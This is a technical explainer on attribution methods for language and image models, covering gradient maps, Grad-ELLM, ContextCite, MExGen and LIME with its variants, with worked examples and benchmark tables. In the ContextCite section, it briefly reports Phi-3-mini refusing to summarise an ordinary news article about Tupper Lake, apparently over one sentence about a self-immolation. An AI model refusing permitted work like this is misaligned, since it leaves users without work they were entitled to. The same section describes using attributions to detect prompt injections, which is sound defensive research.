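The double bars stand for the L2 norm. The result measures how far y can move along v when the embedding of token t changes by a small fixed amount. It equals the norm of the gradient of a single number, v·y, with v held fixed, so one backward pass gives the influence of every token in the prompt. The choice of v determines what the map explains.

In Semantic Scope, v is the row of W for a chosen token, so v·y is that token's logit. The influence is the L2 norm of that logit's gradient, a rule researchers already used for classifiers. Liu and colleagues use Semantic Scope to look for political bias. When LLaMA-3.2 predicted that the subject of a sentence was a "liberal", the map highlighted "Columbia", and for "conservative" it highlighted "the South".

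Fisher Scope explains the predicted distribution over all tokens. The natural measure of how much a perturbation changes this distribution is the KL divergence between the distributions before and after. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so it has its minimum at the original input. Its slope there is zero, and an ordinary gradient map of it would be blank. For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Changing the difference between their logits by 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.005, and changing it by 0.1 gives about 0.00125. Halving the change quarters the divergence, so the divergence per unit of change approaches zero as the change gets smaller.

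The curvature is not zero, however. For a small change δy in the hidden state, the divergence is approximately

½ δyᵀ F δy, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where p is the list of predicted probabilities. F, the Fisher information matrix, is the covariance of the rows of W when each row is weighted by its token's probability. Fisher Scope sets v to the leading eigenvector of F, the direction in which a small movement of y changes the distribution most. With two tokens, this is the direction of the difference between their rows, so Fisher Scope ranks the input exactly as a contrastive gradient does under the L2 norm. With a full vocabulary, it finds the main contrast among the likely tokens without anyone having to name a foil.

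F depends only on W and p, which are both available once the model has made its prediction, so the method still needs only one backward pass. In one example on an inexpensive graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. Using 256 eigenvectors instead of one required 256 backward passes and improved the results only marginally.

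Their example is a translation of Dante's *Inferno*. For "mondo", the model assigned a high probability to "world", and the map highlighted the matching Italian word. For "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" ("I pray thee to bring me to another's mind"), the model's prediction of the English wording was uncertain, and the influence was spread over several Italian words.

Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. Multiplying every logit by a number greater than 1 makes the distribution more sharply peaked, and the length of y acts as such a multiplier. Setting v to y divided by its length gives the gradient of that length. If the direction of y stays fixed, a longer y always means lower entropy, or less uncertainty. But changing an input token usually changes the direction too, so the map captures only part of what affects the model's confidence.

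Liu and colleagues tested all three on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on clues scattered over several sentences, and on IWSLT2017, a set of German passages followed by English translations. They replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting changes in the correct token's log-probability into one score. A more negative score means the map's top-ranked tokens mattered more. The table shows three of the six models.

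| Model and dataset | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, IWSLT2017 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT2017 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
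| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Random scores gave values between −0.18 and −0.42. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly beat the better of the two older methods. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did best on Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT2017.

That count slightly favors the new methods, because it compares the best new method in each case with the best old one, and there are more new methods to choose from. It also doesn't count the plain gradient norm as an older method, because it appears under the name Semantic Scope. Comparing Fisher Scope with Semantic Scope is the fairest test of whether using the whole distribution helps. Fisher Scope did better in all 12 cases, by 0.01 to 0.14. The gains are small, but their consistency is surprising because the test measures the probability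 of one particular token and Fisher Scope never uses that token's identity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on.

The highest scores are not always meaningful. In one test with a series of random numbers, the earliest tokens showed raised influence, which Liu and colleagues attributed to attention sinks. These are early positions that receive a lot of attention in many language models regardless of what they contain.

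### Adding attention weights

The translation comparison described earlier favoured maps made from attention weights, though possibly because of how the test used them. An attention weight measures how strongly a layer draws on a token, but not whether that information affects the prediction. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) combine attention weights with gradients in a method called Grad-ELLM.

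At the last position, an attention layer computes a weighted sum of vectors, one for each earlier token:

o = Σ_i λ_i s_i

Here λ_i is the attention weight of token i and s_i is the vector the layer takes from it (its value vector). A backward pass gives the gradient g of the next token's logit with respect to o. The score of token i in that layer is

H_i = max(0, λ_i × (g·s_i))

Suppose "the" has an attention weight of 0.8 and a dot product with the gradient of 0.1, while "dreadful" has a weight of 0.2 and a dot product of 2. An attention map would highlight "the", but Grad-ELLM multiplies the two numbers, which gives "the" 0.08 and "dreadful" 0.4. It then combines the scores from several layers and normalizes them. If the answer is longer than one token, it repeats the process for each output token. In practice, Huang and Chan replace the attention weights with a flatter version, because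 the real ones concentrate on very few tokens. Negative products become zero, so the map cannot show which words counted against the prediction.

Huang and Chan tested the method on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and five datasets, using a new metric that fixes how much of the input remains on average. When high-scoring tokens were removed, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, at 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up on one and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other. The larger lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where all scores were several times higher than on the other datasets. Averaged over the other four, Grad-ELLM scored 0.550 and plain attention 0.567. When high-scoring tokens were kept instead, no method was clearly best. The case for adding gradients to attention is therefore still weak, although the formula corrects a fault in attention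 maps.

### An example from medicine

Liu, Ding and colleagues used gradient maps in one part of their study of medical decisions, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). They turned the records of 768 women into short descriptions with eight items, including age, blood glucose and number of pregnancies, and asked four models whether each patient's risk of diabetes was HIGH or LOW. Some prompts also stated how much worse it was to miss a patient who would develop diabetes than to flag one who would not.

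The maps were contrastive, since they explained the log-odds of HIGH against LOW. At several layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers took the dot product of the gradient with each token's hidden state at that layer. In the first layer, the signal was scattered, with high scores for "diabetes", "pregnancies", "plasma", "glucose", "Hg", "pedigree" and "148". By layer 29 the pattern had changed, and in the last layer almost no signal remained. This is expected because, after the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final position alone, so the other tokens' hidden states can no longer affect it.

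When the prompt stated that both kinds of error were equally costly, the map looked similar overall, but several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", changed from favouring HIGH to favouring LOW. The prediction also shifted towards LOW, as the log-odds of HIGH fell by a median of 1.125 for this model. The map is consistent with the model's behaviour, but we can't tell from it whether the model weighed the stated costs against the patient's risk or simply reacted to an extra sentence about errors.

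Liu, Ding and colleagues needed a different experiment to find that out. They raised the stated cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, which should push answers towards HIGH, and then did the reverse, which should push them towards LOW. The answers moved in the expected direction in both tests for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. They say their findings are not causal, because they did not intervene on the model's internal states. A high score for "148" is also not evidence about diabetes itself. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions show a feature's effect in the world only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

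### From word pieces to sentences

All of these gradient methods score tokens, but a reader who sees "un" and "happy" in different colours will want one score for the word. Signed scores, such as dot products or integrated gradients, can be added. L2 norms can be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the norm of the gradients joined into one list. If two pieces have gradients with L2 norms of 3 and 4, the joint norm is 5. It measures how fast the output can change when both pieces move together. The sum, 7, would overstate that rate, and the average, 3.5, would understate it. For L1 norms, the joint norm equals the sum.

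Perturbation methods can avoid the problem by removing the whole word. Removing its pieces separately may mislead, because deleting "un" from "unhappy" reverses the word's meaning instead of removing the word.

Summing token scores to score a sentence favors long sentences. A sentence of 40 tokens that score 0.1 each has a total of 4, more than a sentence of five tokens in which one scores 3 and the rest score 0. Averaging the scores penalizes a sentence for containing filler around one decisive word. Removing the whole sentence and measuring the effect avoids the choice between summing and averaging.

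Long prompts are hard to highlight without using large units, such as sentences. In TyDi QA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, the articles have 166 sentences on average and as many as 872. A map of every token in an article would contain thousands of scores, most of them close to zero. A person checking an answer against an article usually needs to know which sentences to read before looking at individual words.

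### Removing sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score the sentences of a prompt by their effect on a whole statement in the answer. They distinguish sentences that led the model to make a statement from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the statement, but one still caused it. ContextCite looks for the cause. It works in four steps:

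1. Make 32 copies of the context, deleting each sentence from each copy with a probability of one half.
2. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would write the original statement, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better than a probability does.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present, and use its weights as the scores.

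The last step uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For the same reason, 32 copies can be enough for a context with many more sentences. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences accounted for nearly all the variation in the log-odds. The procedure is close to LIME's, except that LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

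Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 copies, it matched or beat every alternative at finding sentences whose removal made the statement less likely. The alternatives included removing one sentence at a time, summing attention weights and taking the gradient norm over each sentence's tokens. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Among the gradient rules, the L1 norm did slightly better than the L2 norm, and both beat gradient times input, which fits the earlier results for BERT.

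Computing the scores takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, though the runs can be done in parallel. The same runs can be reused for any statement in that answer. Removing one sentence at a time would take 872 runs for the longest article in TyDi QA.

Sentences are a good unit for finding prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document, because these are usually about a sentence long. ContextCite ranked the injected instruction first more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each. In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and the top-scoring sentence was about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the attack, so that sentence was probably the real reason.

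Sentence scores can go wrong in several ways, most of which Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss:

- **Repeated facts.** Suppose that n sentences state the same fact and the output is 1 as long as any of them remains. Removing one at a time gives each a score of 0. Random removal does better with two copies, because the best linear fit gives each of them 0.5, but the score halves with every further copy. With five copies it is about 0.06, which LASSO may well reduce to zero.
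- **Statements based on earlier statements.** If the answer contains "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may have no source in the context, because the model can work out the age from its own first sentence.
- **Pronouns.** In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie turns "he" into John.
- **Facts the model already knows.** A sentence that states exactly what the answer states can score zero, because the model would have given the same answer without it.

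A user can check for the first problem by setting aside a few of the copies and seeing whether the linear model predicts their log-odds.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as the units. In a question about field goals in an American football game, the top-scoring word was "26", the length in yards of one of the goals in the answer. Word scores again matched or beat the alternatives, but they predicted the effect of random deletions less accurately than sentence scores did. The researchers suggest this is because a statement may depend on many words even when it depends on few sentences, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do, so their effects are less likely to add up. Larger units can therefore make a linear model more accurate and reduce the computation it needs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same fitting procedure to individual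 tokens, with the same log-odds and LASSO penalty.

### From sentences down to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that combines units of different sizes in one map. MExGen first scores whole sentences, then splits the top-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores everything again, keeping the other sentences whole. The final map might have 15 sentences and a dozen phrases.

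MExGen finds phrases with a parser that works out which words in a sentence depend on which. It splits the resulting tree into branches of at most ten tokens, then rejoins fragments that belong together, such as "to" with "the store". The boundaries come from grammar and not from the model being explained, much as superpixels come from the colours in a photograph.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues score units with two main methods. C-LIME fits a linear model as LIME does, but it makes only ten perturbations per unit and changes at most three units at a time to keep the perturbed texts close to the original. L-SHAP changes each unit together with up to two of its near neighbours and averages the effect. With both methods, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. For an article of 20 sentences, C-LIME needs 200 runs in the first round. If it then splits two sentences into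 six phrases each, there are 30 units to score, which takes another 300 runs. If every sentence had six phrases, scoring all 120 phrases from the start would take 1,200 runs.

MExGen also works with models that return only text without probabilities, as many commercial ones do. For these, it has the model answer each perturbed prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. One such measure, BERTScore, compares the embeddings of the tokens in the two answers. When probabilities are available, Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, because maps based on it did well on every measure they used for evaluation.

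They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the widely used SHAP library, by removing up to 20% of each text in order of importance. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Scores are comparable only within a row. XSum and CNN/Daily Mail are sets of news articles to summarize, and SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages.

| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | One unit at a time | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
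|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBART | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but the margins vary widely. For DistilBART, removing one unit at a time was almost as good as C-LIME and took a tenth of the runs. Much of the advantage over PartitionSHAP for that model may come from using sentences and phrases as units, since PartitionSHAP groups tokens in its own way.

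Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company. Slightly more than half (56.2%) preferred a map that mixed sentences with phrases to a map of sentences alone, but the difference was not significant. Participants also thought maps based on BERTScore explained the model better than maps based on its own log-probabilities. This finding concerns plausibility, because participants could not see what the model had used.

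*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen with L-SHAP to three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that answer questions from SQuAD. It first scores the sentences in each passage, then scores only the words in the top-scoring sentence.

Dividing only the top-scoring sentences saves a great deal of computation, but it can miss influential words in the other sentences. "The acting is superb but the plot is dreadful" may have no effect as a whole, because its two halves cancel. MExGen would then leave it undivided and never score "superb" or "dreadful", the two most influential words in the review. A similar problem occurs when a question requires facts from two sentences and only the top one is divided. MExGen lets users choose which sentences to divide, which helps if they already suspect one. Otherwise, they can find such words only by scoring the small units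 in every sentence, which gives up the savings in computation.

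## How LIME scores words and image regions

Like ContextCite and C-LIME, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) switches off random parts of a text and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced this older and more general method in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME explains one prediction at a time. It is model-agnostic because it needs only the model's outputs, so the same program can explain a random forest, a neural network or a commercial model whose weights are secret.

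### The algorithm

To explain the probability that a classifier gives to a class for an input x, LIME takes five steps:

1. Divide x into units that a person can read, such as words or superpixels.
2. Make N copies of x, each with a random set of units switched off.
3. Run the classifier on every copy z and record f(z), the probability of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight π(z), which is larger the more the copy resembles x.
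5. Fit a linear surrogate model g to the recorded probabilities, using at most K units. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

The surrogate's only input is a list z′, with a 1 for each unit that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The classifier may use pixels, embeddings or any other input.

A good surrogate has to imitate the classifier closely and still be simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues express this as a search for the g that minimizes

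L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L is the surrogate's unfaithfulness near x, and Ω is its complexity. For L they use the squared error, with each copy counted according to its weight:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The weights come from an exponential kernel, where D is a distance and σ is the kernel's width:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Cosine distance here equals 1 minus the square root of the share of units still present. With this distance and a width of 0.25, a copy that keeps 81% of its units gets a weight of 0.85, one that keeps half gets 0.25, and one that keeps a quarter gets 0.02. Copies that have lost most of the input therefore hardly affect the fit.

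Ω is zero if g uses at most K units and infinite otherwise, so no explanation can use more than K. Finding the best K units exactly is impractical, since a text of 100 words contains about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use LASSO, relaxing its penalty until K units have nonzero coefficients, and then refit those K by ordinary least squares. By default, their Python library, lime, instead adds units one at a time if K is six or less. For larger K, it fits all the units and keeps the K with the largest coefficients. In both cases, it then fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients.

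Limiting the explanation to K words keeps the map readable but leaves most of the text unhighlighted. With K = 6, a reader cannot tell the seventh most influential word from a word that had no effect.

### Switching off a word or a patch

Switching off a word can mean deleting it. For "I hate this movie", the copies include "I this movie" and "I hate". By default, the lime package deletes every occurrence of a word at once and gives one score per distinct word, so the two uses of "good" in "good actors, good script" share a score. The documentation recommends a different setting for classifiers that use word order, as all current language models do. This setting scores each position separately and replaces each switched-off word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ".

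As with integrated gradients, using the model's own mask token may be better than deleting words. The version of LIME in ferret, another explanation library, masks tokens by default. The two options change the input's meaning in different ways. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good", which is clearly favourable, while masking it leaves a gap that could just as well have held "very".

For images, Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the superpixel. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) lists other common replacements, including black, a blurred copy of the superpixel and its average colour. Each can hide a superpixel's importance. The average colour of a patch of clear sky is almost the same blue, so replacing the patch with it barely changes the picture, and the sky scores close to zero even if the classifier relies on it. The same happens when black replaces parts of the picture that were already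 black.

### Forming superpixels

SLIC and Quickshift are the two segmentation algorithms people most often use with LIME. Both describe a pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position, but they group the pixels differently.

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from the number of superpixels the user wants. For 50 superpixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it places 50 centres on a grid with a spacing S of about 32 pixels. Each pixel joins the nearest centre, where

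distance² = (difference in colour)² + m² × (distance in pixels / S)²

Each centre then moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the two steps repeat, usually about ten times. The algorithm is fast because it compares each pixel only with nearby centres. The user also sets the compactness, m. A large m gives nearly square patches, and a small m gives ragged ones that follow the edges in the picture.

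Quickshift, the default in lime, estimates a density for each pixel, which is high if many nearby pixels have a similar colour. It links each pixel to the closest one with a higher density, so following the links leads to a local peak in density. It then cuts any link longer than a set maximum, and each group of pixels that remains connected forms a superpixel. The user sets this maximum and the size of the neighbourhood used to estimate density, but not the number of superpixels, so a busy photograph produces more of them than a plain one. Unless the user fixes a random seed for the segmentation, lime draws a new one each time, so the superpixels can differ slightly between runs on the same photograph.

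### Two words that interact

Suppose a classifier reads the review "not good", and we weight all four possible copies equally. The table shows the probability of a favourable review from the classifier and from the best linear fit.

| Copy | Classifier | Linear fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.725 | +0.175 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.225 | +0.175 |
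| no words | 0.5 | 0.675 | −0.175 |

When all points have equal weight, a word's coefficient is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "not" this is 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45, and for "good" it is 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05. The map would highlight "not" strongly and leave "good" almost blank. The fit is off by 0.175 at every point, and its R-squared, the share of the variation it explains, is about 0.63.

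"Good" does have a large effect, but the effect depends on the other word. Without "not", adding "good" raises the probability by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. With "not", it lowers the probability by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1. The coefficient of +0.05 is the average of the two. We can reproduce all four probabilities exactly by adding a term for the two words together:

f = 0.5 − 0.1 × not + 0.4 × good − 0.7 × (not × good)

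The last term is the interaction, which a linear surrogate cannot represent. The fit spreads the missing 0.7 evenly over the four copies, leaving an error of 0.175 on each.

The kernel changes the answer too. If copies that lack one word count for less than the original, and the empty copy for less still, the coefficients shift:

| Weight of original, one word missing, both missing | "not" | "good" |
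|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Limit of a very narrow kernel | −0.80 | −0.30 |

In the limit, the coefficients equal the occlusion scores. The score for "good" changes from slightly favourable to clearly unfavourable, although the classifier and the review are the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *BayLIME* that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings, and that people try several and see whether the explanations make sense. Choosing settings this way favours explanations that seem plausible.

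Scoring "not good" as one unit removes the problem. The phrase's attribution is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the surrogate fits both remaining copies perfectly, but the map no longer shows how the two words produce the result.

### What Ribeiro and colleagues found with it

The best-known image example from Ribeiro and colleagues is a photograph of a Labrador playing an acoustic guitar. Inception, Google's image classifier, gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. They made a separate map for each class with K = 10, showing only superpixels with positive coefficients. The map for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggests why the network confused the two instruments. Showing maps for several classes partly addresses Rudin's complaint about showing a map only for the correct class. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that such maps increase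 trust by showing that the network is not behaving unreasonably, but they base this on how natural the regions look to a person.

Their text example has firmer support. They trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the posts held back for testing correctly. For one post, however, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was using the word as a shortcut that also worked on the test posts, so testing could not reveal the problem. Even with the headers removed, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

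Anyone can also check LIME's coefficients by deleting words and seeing how much the model's output changes. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post by the method's developers, describes a random forest trained on the same two newsgroups. The forest gave one message a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and LIME gave "Host" and "NNTP" coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the actual result was close to that. For "not good", the equal-weight coefficients happen to give the right change when both words are deleted, a rise of 0.40 from 0.1 to 0.5. But they fail when only "not" is deleted, which should raise the probability by 0.45 and actually raises it by 0.8.

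Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of LIME. First, the units may be unable to express what the classifier responds to. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels explains the label, because the tint is everywhere. Word order poses the same problem in text, because switching words off never rearranges them. Second, the classifier may be far from linear even close to the input, as with the phrase "not good". To detect this, they suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user the result. The lime library returns an R-squared with every explanation. A low value is a sign that the coefficients are unreliable, but it does not show which words interact.

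### What an explanation costs

Nearly all of LIME's running time goes into running the classifier on the copies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 copies, but about ten minutes per image for Inception. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues found that a limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100 copies with Inception V3. At that speed, the 1,000 copies that lime makes of an image by default would take more than three minutes. Three repeated runs with 100 copies gave visibly different maps of the same dog.

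In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) timed LIME with 256 copies on a professional graphics card. The average was 16.1 with SLIC and 28.6 with Quickshift, presumably in seconds, so the choice of segmentation algorithm alone can nearly double the total time. Kuturin and colleagues (2026) took 5 seconds to blur 48 superpixels one by one, or about a tenth of a second per run. At that rate, 1,000 copies would take about 100 seconds.

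LIME is therefore several times faster than in 2016, but still slow compared with computing a gradient map. Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-CLIP*, write that perturbation methods for medical images need hundreds of runs per explanation. They cut the time by up to 60% by altering only the parts of a scan that a second model identifies as anatomically relevant. However, the resulting map cannot show whether the model being explained relies on anything outside those parts, such as a marker in the corner of the scan.

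For text, lime makes 5,000 copies by default, about 150 times as many as ContextCite. This is practical for a small classifier but hardly so for a large language model. The same copies can be used for every class, since only the surrogate has to be refitted.

### Choosing which explanations to read

One explanation covers one prediction, and nobody has time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick to choose a small, varied set. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations to read. The program explains many inputs and puts the results in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each word. W_ij is the absolute value of word j's coefficient in explanation i. The importance of a word is

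I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

and the value of a set of explanations is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of them. A word counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it.

Suppose there are three explanations:

| | "Posting" | "Host" | "church" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Message 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Message 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

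Messages 1 and 2 are each worth 1.6, and message 3 is worth 0.6. But once the program has picked message 1, message 2 adds nothing, so the second pick is message 3. Picking the two messages with the highest individual values would have shown the reader the same two words twice.

Finding the best set is intractable for large collections, so the program picks one explanation at a time, always the one that adds the most value. The value function is submodular, so an explanation adds less the more the set already contains. This guarantees that the greedy procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people chose the better of two classifiers more often with explanations picked this way than with ones picked at random.

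A weakness of the formula is that it counts a word as covered even if the word's coefficient in the chosen explanation is tiny. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. By default, lime explains 1,000 inputs and keeps five, which for text means running the classifier five million times. The procedure does not carry over directly to images, because superpixels, unlike words such as "Posting", cannot be matched directly from one input to another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by features such as their colours, but left this to later work.

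### Variants

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 50 modified versions of LIME. It groups them by the step each one changes and by five problems: copies that are not close enough to the input, a surrogate that fits poorly, explanations that are hard to read, results that vary between runs, and heavy computation. About half of the methods have no public code. Many of the papers compare a new method only with the original LIME, so the survey cannot identify the best version. The names are also easy to confuse, since G-LIME, gLIME and GLIME are three different methods.

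Variation between runs has received the most attention. The copies are random, so the scores are too, although Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, proved that they settle to a limit as the number of copies grows. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ask how many copies are enough. LASSO adds units one at a time, each time taking the one that correlates best with whatever the surrogate has not yet accounted for. S-LIME tests whether the winner's lead over the runner-up is large enough that a fresh set of copies would probably produce the same winner. If not, it increases the number of copies from n to

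n′ = n × (lead required / lead observed)²

with both leads measured in standard errors. If 1,000 copies give a lead of 0.8 and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME makes about 4,200 copies and starts again.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 600 values in a patient's record. For one patient, two runs of LIME with 1,000 copies ranked the same value first only 37% of the time. Runs of S-LIME always did, but they could use up to 100,000 copies, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the test from that of the extra copies. When two units are almost equally important, even the largest practical number of copies may not be enough to tell them apart, so the method needs an upper limit.

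BayLIME, by Zhao and colleagues, adds outside information instead. It combines LIME's estimate with a prior estimate, which may come from explanations of similar inputs or from another method, such as Grad-CAM. In the simplest case, with one unit and equal weights, the result is

(λ × prior + m × estimate) / (λ + m)

where m is the effective number of copies and λ is the number of copies the prior is worth. With a prior of 0.6, an estimate of 0.2 and λ = m = 100, the score is 0.4. The prior does not depend on the random copies or on the kernel, so the scores vary less with both. If the prior is wrong, however, BayLIME repeats part of the error in every run.

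GLIME changes which copies the program makes. Tan and colleagues point out that LIME switches off each superpixel with a probability of one half, so with 20 superpixels only about 2 copies in 100,000 are missing at most one. The kernel gives the rest almost no weight. With straight-line (L2) distance and a width of 0.25, a copy with 10 of 20 superpixels has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty therefore dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, leaving their order to chance. In their tests on ImageNet photographs, the top 20 superpixels from two runs had an overlap of only about 0.4 (the number shared divided by the number in either set), even with more than 2,000 copies. This explanation depends on the distance measure, though. Under cosine distance, the default in lime, the same copy has a weight of about 0.25.

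One version of GLIME favours copies close to the original through sampling instead of weighting. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and weights all copies equally, which leads to the same limit as LIME. Tan and colleagues report stable results with 200 to 400 copies at a width of 0.25. By their formula, however, the chance of switching off a given superpixel at that width is about one in nine million, so a few hundred copies would almost certainly all be identical to the original. Repeated runs would then agree, but they would not measure the effect of any superpixel. The method makes more sense at a width of 1, where the formula switches off 27% of the superpixels. Another version adds random noise to the picture, so no replacement colour is needed. SmoothGrad is a special case of this framework, and the plain gradient is its limit as the noise approaches zero.

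DSEG-LIME, which Knab, Marton and Bartelt present in *Beyond Pixels*, replaces superpixels with regions from Segment Anything, a neural network trained to outline objects. It discards regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree based on how much of one region lies inside another, so a windscreen almost wholly inside a car is treated as part of the car. It adds pixels that belong to no region to the nearest one. LIME then scores the largest regions. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the top-scoring regions into their parts and scores again, much as MExGen does with sentences and phrases.

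The new regions changed the results of removal tests far more than the choice among LIME, S-LIME, BayLIME and GLIME did. Across 16 repeated runs, the average standard deviation of a coefficient was between 0.010 and 0.012 for every combination of segmentation and variant. Each image had only about 21 regions, so there was probably little instability for the variants to reduce. Using fewer regions may be the simplest way to get repeatable scores, if the regions suit the task. Knab and colleagues warn that DSEG-LIME may do worse than ordinary superpixels on images whose meaningful parts take specialist knowledge to recognize.

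All four variants, as tested, keep a linear surrogate, so at best they would return the same misleading coefficients for "not good" more reliably. Other methods in the survey replace the linear surrogate. QLIME fits a quadratic model, LIMEtree fits regression trees, and Anchors, by Ribeiro and colleagues, returns rules, for example that "not good" indicates a negative review. A quadratic surrogate with a term for every pair of words would reproduce the example exactly, but a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, so a reader would again have too many scores to take in.

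## How XRAI builds regions from pixel scores

LIME divides a photograph into regions, hides some of them, and measures how the prediction changes. XRAI instead scores every pixel first, using integrated gradients, and then pools the scores within regions without hiding any. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, based the method on the observation that a single pixel's integrated gradients score can be badly wrong even when the total for a larger region is steady. The name stands for "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals", according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, which documents the version Google offers as a cloud service.

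### Two pixels that matter equally

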